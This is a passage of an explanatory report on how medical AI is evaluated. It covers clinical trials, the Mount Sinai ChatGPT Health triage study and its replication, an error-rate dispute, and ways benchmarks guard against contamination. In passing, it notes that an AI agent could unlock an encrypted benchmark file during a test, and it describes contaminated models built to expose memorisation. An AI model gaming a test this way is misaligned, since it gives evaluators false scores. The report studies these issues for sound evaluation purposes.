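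Access to AI improved the plans by a modest but statistically significant amount. The difference was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but physicians chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those who used AI had short conversations with it, averaging 1.8 exchanges. Physicians with AI help still scored lower than the leading models did alone.

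Physicians left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans, but they also included appropriate actions that the model had not suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model, if they had added all of its suggestions to their plans.

Nobody observed those combined plans, and the scoring may favor them, because a longer plan misses fewer of the actions on NOHARM's list. The strict judge may also have exaggerated the physicians' omissions, as it may have for the models. Some omissions were surely real mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show how many would have affected a patient.

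Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy was 82.6% with it, up from 70.8%. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. Across the 736 pairs of answers, that works out to about 110 of 215 mistakes corrected and about 23 correct answers (4%) changed to wrong ones. The rise in average accuracy hides the cases in which the model misled physicians.

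### A conversational system in a Boston clinic

Studies in real clinics use patients instead of written cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. *The Lancet* has since published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

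A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop any that might cause harm, and never had to. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors stepped in more gently three times, once to correct an error in which AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. They also spoke to each patient afterwards to clear up any errors. The result therefore applies to AMIE with a doctor watching, in a group that excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health complaints and people without a computer.

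Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and had it at the top in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know whether AMIE or a doctor had written each diagnosis and plan rated AMIE's about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

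The 90% is hard to interpret because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Those diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment, and many of the clinic's doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient. If the suggestions influenced the diagnoses, AMIE was partly graded against its own output. Its accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, although it was still high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

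The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE helped patients. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial that will have a control group, in collaboration with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

### A trial that measured patients' health

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues went further and counted how many patients failed to recover. Their trial took place at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care. The table compares the trial with the other studies.

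| Study | Who used the model | Cases | Compared with | Measured effect on health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public | Written scenarios | People using their usual sources | No |
| Breda and colleagues | Public | Their own symptoms | Other versions of the chatbot | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors | Written cases | Doctors without AI | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Patients before seeing a doctor | Their own symptoms | No control group | No |
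| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers | Patients in the clinic | Clinical officers without AI | Yes, over 14 days |

The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). It checks the clinical officer's notes in the background and raises a red alert when it detects a serious problem. The team randomly assigned it to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients in 2025. Experts decided which patients had treatment failure within 14 days.

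Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officer didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients overall, so the tool had few failures to prevent. It may have prevented some, but the trial didn't establish that it prevented any.

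The tool looked better when expert reviewers examined the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Yet the team found no improvement in how clinical officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. A tool that comments on clinicians' notes may improve those notes more than it improves patient care.

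Clinical officers also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses to be safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 72% of cases.

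## Medical products, their performance claims and the ChatGPT Health dispute

There is no documented case of a patient's injury being traced to an inflated benchmark score. For a score to cause an injury, a developer would have to overstate what its product can do, and a hospital or patient would have to rely on the claim. The product would then have to make a mistake that a better test would have predicted, and somebody would have to act on it.

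There is some evidence for each of these steps, but no single case has evidence for all of them. Texas accused a company of misleading hospitals about its error rate. Researchers have recorded chatbots giving unsafe advice about written cases. In the study of 46 physicians, about 4% of correct answers became wrong after the physicians consulted a model. A lawsuit mentioned by Healthcare Brew (2026) accuses ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach", but it concerns the chatbot's behavior, not a misleading test score.

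The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has been hurt, because an injury of this kind could easily go unnoticed. To link an injury to a misleading score, a hospital would have to remember which score persuaded it to buy the product and show that an accurate one would have changed its decision. A patient who stayed at home with a worsening asthma attack might never tell a doctor about the chatbot.

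### An error rate that Texas disputed

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. According to HIPAA Journal, the company used "hallucination" to mean incorrect or misleading output. In a press release about its millionth summary, the company counted severe errors per summary, and its chief executive expected fewer than one per million.

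A rate like this depends on which errors the company considers severe and on how carefully anyone looks for them. Suppose reviewers compare $n$ summaries with the patients' records and find no severe error. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need

$$(1-0.00001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx 300{,}000$$

Few companies could afford to have clinicians check 300,000 summaries. If a company instead waits for busy doctors to report mistakes, the error rate it reports may be low because most mistakes go unreported.

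At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The state attorney general investigated, alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, and announced a non-financial settlement on September 18, 2024. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes its disclosure requirements. Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating its error rate. HIPAA Journal reports that the company also disputed the attorney general's press release and that the agreement allowed for rescission after one year.

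The case therefore ended without a court deciding whether the rate was wrong. The attorney general's office alleged potential harm to patients, a much weaker claim than that a summary injured someone. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces on September 30, 2025, according to Mergr's *Smarter Technologies Acquires Pieces*. Dallas Innovates reports that the company used Pieces' note-writing technology in a new product called SmarterNotes.

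### What OpenAI published about ChatGPT Health

OpenAI published no performance figure when it announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, whereas Pieces published a very precise one that was hard to check. ChatGPT Health was a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes two years of work with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. OpenAI also evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, its own benchmark of health conversations, but the announcement doesn't give the score.

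The amount of feedback shows how much work went into the product, but not how often the product misses an emergency. A HealthBench score would have been more useful, even though OpenAI's network of physicians helped shape both the model and the benchmark.

OpenAI wrote that Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But in the same announcement, it wrote that physicians had helped shape how urgently Health encourages people to see a clinician. Advice about urgency was therefore part of the design, and testing it was fair even if OpenAI didn't want people to rely on it in an emergency.

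On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began offering Health to adults across the United States, with newer models. Its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of challenging health tasks, and that physicians tested the product extensively before release. The announcement doesn't give scores either, so readers can't tell whether the newer models were one point better or twenty, or whether they had improved at recognizing emergencies or only at explaining lab results.

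### Where the 52% comes from

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 clinical scenarios. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and lab results. The researchers made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 responses.

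Each response had to include one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had decided the correct letters in advance, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring letters.

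On the vignettes with a single correct letter, ChatGPT Health chose correctly 93.0% of the time when the answer was B and 76.9% when it was C, but only 35.2% when it was A and 48.4% when it was D. The errors on A were less dangerous because they sent people who could have stayed at home to a doctor. The news covered the result for D, where ChatGPT Health recommended C in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%).

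All 64 responses came from four vignettes, two about a worsening asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The under-triage rates with and without measurements were 81% and 94% for asthma, and 31% and 0% for ketoacidosis.

The 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness, so they are closer to 16 repeats of one question than to 16 patients. If the sample is taken to be the four vignettes, their rates have a standard deviation of 43.7 points, and the standard error of the average is

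$$\frac{43.7}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 21.9$$

points. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, or about 70 points. It covers everything from 0% to 100%. The study shows that ChatGPT Health repeatedly chose the wrong letter for one asthma patient, but it can't show how often the product misses emergencies in general.

A referee pointed out the small number of emergencies, according to the study's published review file. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%, but that isn't a general rate either, because it depends on which conditions the team chose.

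The same referee objected that the product "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variants hardly change its answers. The team agreed that it hadn't tested 960 independent scenarios. At another referee's suggestion, the team also replaced a title about "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" with one that names the product.

### Asthma, ketoacidosis and the missing option

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) is 320, compared with a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised, which the team considers a warning of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences, advised "prompt" medical attention and chose C.

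None of the four letters means "see a doctor today". A model that recommends going to an urgent care clinic within hours has to choose either the emergency room now or a wait of 24 to 48 hours. The letter can then sound less urgent than the written explanation. But a patient who reads "24 to 48 hours" may well wait until the next day, so the wrong letter still matters.

The ketoacidosis errors are harder to excuse. In five of the 16 responses to the version with lab results, ChatGPT Health chose C, even though its explanations mentioned ketoacidosis and the risk that it could get worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition. Without the lab results, it chose D every time. The normal values among the results may have led it to choose C, but one scenario is not enough to establish that.

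ChatGPT Health's stated confidence gave little warning of these mistakes. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones across the study, and the team found no significant link between confidence and accuracy when comparing answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem using 112 vignettes. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

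### The suicide alerts

The Mount Sinai team also checked whether a banner with a suicide and crisis hotline number appeared when a patient described suicidal thoughts. Unlike the triage letter, the banner didn't require the model to fit its advice into one of four categories. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no lab results and in none of the 16 when the vignette included them.

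In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were unreliable. By the team's classification, the alert appeared in 17% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 24% of responses to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to those with passive thoughts. If the alerts had been fully inverted, the passive group would have had the highest rate, not the lowest. Almost all of the difference between the first two groups comes from one scenario in each, and the team told the referees that it had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity.

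### OpenAI's objection and the researchers' defense

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of the product's real-world performance. The company also said it had built the product for conversations with several exchanges and was still improving it, according to Medical Economics.

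Ramaswamy and colleagues had already conceded part of this to the referees, acknowledging that requiring a letter answer might hide the hedged advice a model would give in an open conversation, and that they had tried only one prompt template. They defended the letters on the grounds that someone has to interpret free-text advice. They also argued that their vignettes were an easy test because the descriptions were complete and well organized, and that a product that fails on them is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account.

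That argument holds only if the format itself doesn't cause failures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this assumption in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They used other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

### When a forced letter lowers the score

The Australian team started with 17 scenarios it had written with the help of language models. For one asthma case, it ran five models 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text, keeping the medical content the same. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

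| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care every time they could answer in their own words. Anyone who saw only their letter answers would conclude that they couldn't recognize this emergency, so here the test understated what they could do.

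In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed triage failures to the evaluation format, not the models' ability. They have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation improves performance, because their second experiment gave evidence against it. That experiment tested six models in four formats on Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants. The table shows how often the models gave an accepted answer.

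| Wording of the case | Answer format | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original instructions, with a letter | 81.8 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4 |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7 |

The six models scored 3.1 points lower on free text in a patient's wording than on the original prompt. The team found the difference significant ($p = 0.020$), but their test treated the 360 combinations of model and vignette as independent. All six models had answered the same 60 vignettes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on these vignettes in Mount Sinai's data, so its overall accuracy was close to that of the six models.

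### The four emergencies again

The format mattered much more for the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how many responses recommended going to the emergency room immediately. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

| | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording and free text | Six models, patient's wording and letter |
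|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

In free text, the six models had almost the same under-triage rate as ChatGPT Health. Every answer that counted as under-triage was graded C. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The LLM judges were told to grade the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often graded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the models had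 to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency room every time.

The design can't show how much of this difference comes from the grading. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so they may actually have given less urgent advice in free text. A patient without a ketone meter might also overlook the instruction to go to the emergency room if they couldn't check their ketones. One physician on the Australian team judged that two sampled answers on these symptom-only vignettes were safe and that C was appropriate, but two answers are a very small sample.

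The matching under-triage rates of about 50% are also partly a coincidence, because the systems failed on different versions of the ketoacidosis case and so could endanger different patients. ChatGPT Health made its errors on the version with lab results, which all six models got right in every format. In free text, the six models missed the version without lab results, which ChatGPT Health had always got right.

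The format also doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health did so badly on the asthma case that included measurements. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16. Mount Sinai's log lists ChatGPT Health's underlying model as gpt-5-mini, and the newer or larger models in the replication may have been better at this case. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the 52% no longer describes the product people use.

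The replication also used only the simplest variant of each vignette. In a smaller experiment, the team ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16 of 32 responses. For ketoacidosis, it recommended emergency care in all eight responses when the vignette had no remark meant to sway it, but in only one of eight when it did. A test without those remarks would not have revealed this weakness.

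ChatGPT Health was less sensitive to such remarks in clear-cut cases. But when two letters were acceptable, it departed from its usual advice in 13.3% of responses with the remarks, up from 3.3% without them. About half of all the changes were toward less urgent care.

### Whether the asthma patient needed the emergency room

In the symptoms-only asthma case, the six models in the main replication usually recommended less urgent care than the answer key required, whatever the format, and so did ChatGPT Health. These systems may share a weakness, although GPT-5.2 didn't show it in the smaller experiment. Alternatively, the answer key may be too strict. The Australian physician who reviewed the models' answers didn't agree that the patient had to go to the emergency room immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues based their answer on asthma guidelines, and their three physicians agreed closely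 across the vignettes ($\kappa = 0.90$). But one of the three had also compiled the guideline evidence for each case, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared starting point.

Additional physicians who worked on neither study could settle how urgent the case is, and adding a same-day care option would help. If most of them chose it, many of ChatGPT Health's asthma errors would look less serious, but its advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would still allow too long a wait.

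In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Nadkarni said that ChatGPT Health got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time". The results fit that description, but two conditions are too few to establish a general pattern. A larger test could include many illnesses at several stages, from first symptoms to obvious emergency, and record when each system first recommends the emergency room.

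Such a test would also have to let the model ask questions. About 60% of the free-text answers in the replication made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks for a piece of information gets the same reply. This would avoid the problem in the Oxford trial, where simulated patients behaved too much alike, but it would still leave out how real people answer.

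Even the instructions before a case can change a model's score considerably. The Australian team tried a prompt that asked models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% on the 60 rewritten vignettes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. Each result comes from a single run.

### Physician review in Utah

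Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a center at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses the Mount Sinai study and the Oxford trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and argues that the decisive test for patient-facing AI will be how it performs in real-world triage. Utah is gathering evidence from real patients on a much less dangerous task. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

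Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the system has made it. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they still find none after 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits are far higher than the rate Pieces advertised, but the number of patients and the method of checking are public.

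During the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it, but later reviews can only correct a mistake that has already reached the patient. The weekly samples will also be slow to reveal rare mistakes. If one prescription in 200 were unsafe and the physician checked 20 a week, finding the first unsafe one would take about ten weeks on average. Changing the underlying model after the 500th patient would also make the earlier reviews less relevant, just as OpenAI's newer models have made the Mount Sinai results less relevant.

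Physician review mainly measures whether doctors agree with the prescriptions. A doctor who sees only the information the AI had may miss the same things, such as a rash that isn't acne or a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. Finding those mistakes would require following up with patients after treatment and comparing their outcomes with those of people who saw a doctor.

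## Tests designed to stay uncontaminated

Following patients after treatment is slow, so developers and hospitals will keep using benchmarks to compare models. Benchmark makers have four main ways to keep questions out of training data. They can hide the questions, collect new ones after a model's training cutoff, alter or generate them for each test, or publish them with a marker or in encrypted form so that developers can leave them out of training.

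### A public set and a private set

NOHARM, the benchmark of consultations with specialists, has a private set containing 70% of its cases. Wu and colleagues published the other 30%, with their grading rubrics, in June 2026, so anyone can inspect them. If a developer trains a model on the public cases, the model should do suspiciously better on those than on the private ones.

This comparison works only if the two sets test the same thing. Models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95, so the public cases rank models much as the private ones do. This doesn't show that the models were uncontaminated, because adding ten points to every model's public score would not change the correlation.

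Wu and colleagues built two deliberately contaminated systems to see what cheating would look like. The first was Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt. The second was MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, trained on 330 public examples. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the other models showed this pattern.

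The gap is a usable alarm for heavy memorization, but mild contamination could escape it. With a correlation of 0.95, a model's public score typically differs from the value predicted by its private score by

$$\sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 0.31$$

standard deviations of the public scores. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical difference would be about 3 points, and a model that had gained 3 points from contamination wouldn't stand out. The alarm would also fail if the private cases leaked, because training on both sets would raise both scores and close the gap.

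### How secret questions get out

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools for connections with zero data retention, under which a company doesn't store the text it receives. But eight language models also received every case, to suggest possible actions while the team prepared the rubrics. The LLM judge runs on Google's Gemini models, so Google's servers receive the private rubrics, which are the answer key. In the experiment with 101 physicians, each physician could use any AI product for two of the cases and may have pasted them into it. This doesn't show that any company stored the cases or trained on them, but a private test set can leak even if nobody publishes it.

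Avoiding a model developer's servers can make a test result less precise. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a mostly secret mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, "for data security", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch AI used only 100 of the 290 private problems in the main set, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

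Another solution is to use each question only once. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The mathematicians first tried the problems on several models through zero-retention connections, but couldn't include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in these trials because it wasn't available that way. The organizers then ran four AI systems and published the problems, solutions and logs within days. A leak during the final test would have mattered little, since the problems were about to become public. But each round needs new problems, and this one also needed about 30 expert referees. With only ten problems, each one also accounts for ten percentage points of a system's score.

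Unpublished problems can still resemble published ones. Three of the four systems solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's published proof of a similar result. Several solutions copied the earlier paper's terms and labels without citing it. Adapting a known proof takes mathematical skill, but the organizers wanted problems that required an unusual insight.

### Collecting new cases every week

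LiveMedBench relies on new cases instead of secret ones. Yan and colleagues built it to grow every week, in five steps:

1. A program gathers discussions from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. It keeps text-only threads with a reply from a verified physician.
2. A small language model extracts the patient's account, the question and the physician's advice.
3. A larger model checks that the account contains more than half of the facts needed to answer the question. It also compares the advice with guidelines and research, and discards the case if any part of the advice contradicts them.
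4. The small model checks every detail against the original thread.
5. The small model turns the advice into a rubric, with six criteria on average. GPT-4.1 later uses the rubric to grade other models' answers.

Advice can pass these checks with little support. Each part scores 1 if the retrieved evidence supports it and 0.5 if the evidence doesn't mention it, and the advice as a whole must score above 0.5 to pass. If the overall score is an average, advice with one supported part and nine unmentioned ones would score 0.55 and pass.

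Two physicians reviewed a random sample of 50 cases and approved about 98% of the advice, with a middling mark counting as approval. This is reassuring, but with one bad case in 50, the true rate of bad cases could still be about one in ten. One physician also rejected 4% of the rubric criteria, and the other rejected 9%.

Another doctor might give different but equally good advice, and a model that gave such advice would lose points. GPT-5.2's leading score of 39.2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how doctors would score on the same cases. GPT-4.1's grades also had a correlation of only 0.54 with the physicians' grades, though this was higher than the 0.26 it reached without a rubric.

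Scores from different weeks aren't directly comparable, because nothing keeps the difficulty or the mix of specialties constant. The weekly batches are also small. The 2,756 cases cover about three years, or roughly 17 a week, so collecting 300 new ones would take about four months.

Yan and colleagues call the benchmark "contamination-free", but its cases go back to January 2023. Only cases posted after a model's cutoff are new to that model, so each model has a different set of new cases. A fair comparison would use only cases newer than every model's cutoff. The team lists January 2026 as the date for one of its models, Baichuan M3, which would rule out nearly the whole collection. The threads and the physicians' replies are also on the public web, so a model with web search could find the answers during the test.

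In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn published case reports into multiple-choice questions, which they plan to replace twice a year. They keep the mix of cases steadier by aiming for 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups. These quotas prevent a run of skin cases from moving the score, though a run of unusually hard cases still could. OpenAI's o3 wrote the questions, and 239 physicians reviewed them at a cost of about $42,000.

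The slower schedule makes it easier for source reports to enter training data before the benchmark is released. LiveClin's first edition used reports from the first half of 2025 and appeared in February 2026. Yan and colleagues list August 2025 as GPT-5.2's cutoff, so that model could have been trained on those reports.

In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues give the model part of a newly published drug label, trial report or guideline and ask it questions about the text. Memory should help less when the answer is in the prompt, but the test then measures reading more than medical knowledge.

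BioPulse-QA also shows that a new document can contain old information. One of its example questions uses the label for Iclusig, a leukemia drug that US regulators first approved in 2012. The team assumed that training data for all four models it tested ended in December 2023, but Yan and colleagues list August 2024 for one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Altering the questions

Writing new questions by hand is expensive. The 448 questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, cost more than $120,000 (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*). A program can make new questions from old ones much more cheaply.

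Suppose a question asks for a dose of paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram for a patient who weighs 20 kg, so the answer is 300 mg. A program can change the weight for each test and recalculate the answer, so memorizing "300 mg" doesn't help a model. But at 80 kg the formula would give 1,200 mg, and the answer key would be wrong because the usual maximum single dose is 1,000 mg. A model can also learn the template, as Olmo 3 did with the murder mysteries in MuSR.

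Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions, from swapping in synonyms to having a language model write related questions. They started with ten models that had passed three contamination tests, then trained them on the original benchmarks. Their two measures are

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[r_i = s_i], \qquad \text{resistance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i]$$

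Here $r_i$ is 1 if the clean model answers original question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the clean and contaminated models' results on the altered question. High fidelity means the alteration hardly changes which questions a clean model gets right. High resistance means training on the original questions hardly changes the results on the altered ones. The table gives both as percentages for MMLU after mild contamination.

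| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 88.2 |
| Synonyms | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| Options in a different order | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| Six changes combined | 68.6 | 90.1 |
| New questions on related facts | 65.5 | 97.1 |

None of the 20 methods did well on both measures. Light rewording barely reduced the effect of contamination. Heavier rewriting sometimes made the question invalid. One rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

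Fidelity is a strict measure, however. Reordering the options alone changed whether a model was right on 19% of questions, so some of the mismatch probably comes from guessing. A new test also doesn't need to match the old one question by question. GSM1k replaced every GSM8K problem and was still a good check for score inflation, because checks with people had confirmed that the two tests were about equally hard.

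Experts can catch broken alterations, but this takes time. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose 10 harmless changes from 20 that a language model had suggested, so they reviewed 2,000 suggestions to get 1,000 variants. Wu and colleagues report that every model did worse on the variants, but they plotted each model's worst score as the number of variants grew. The worst of several scores tends to fall as more are added, even if the variants are no harder than the original cases.

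### Markers and encryption

Benchmark makers who publish their questions can put a marker, usually a long random string, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The marker also helps outsiders detect contamination, because a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on text that contains it. However, that text may have been a discussion of the marker rather than the benchmark.

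A marker works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions copy the marker too. A student who posts one MedQA question on a forum has no reason to include it. Paraphrases and translations usually omit it.

Encryption depends less on developers' cooperation. The benchmark maker publishes a scrambled file with the password beside it. A program that collects web pages for training gets meaningless characters, while a researcher can unlock the file and check the questions. The protection ends when somebody posts an unlocked copy. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code could also unlock the file during a test.

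Encryption can also hide the answers for a short time. In February 2026, First Proof's organizers published their first ten problems with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later. Anyone could attempt the problems, and the organizers couldn't quietly change the answers after seeing the attempts.

### Errors that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't correct questions they aren't allowed to read. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's 350 problems. It had published only 12 of the 350. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

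For comparison, outside experts estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a public benchmark, were faulty. Secrecy probably explains only part of the difference, because some FrontierMath problems take a specialist days to solve and are much harder to check.

Publishing a random sample of a private test's cases would let outsiders estimate how many of the rest are faulty. If NOHARM's 30 public cases were such a sample and reviewers found no faults in them, up to about 10% of the private cases could still be faulty.

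### Who owned FrontierMath

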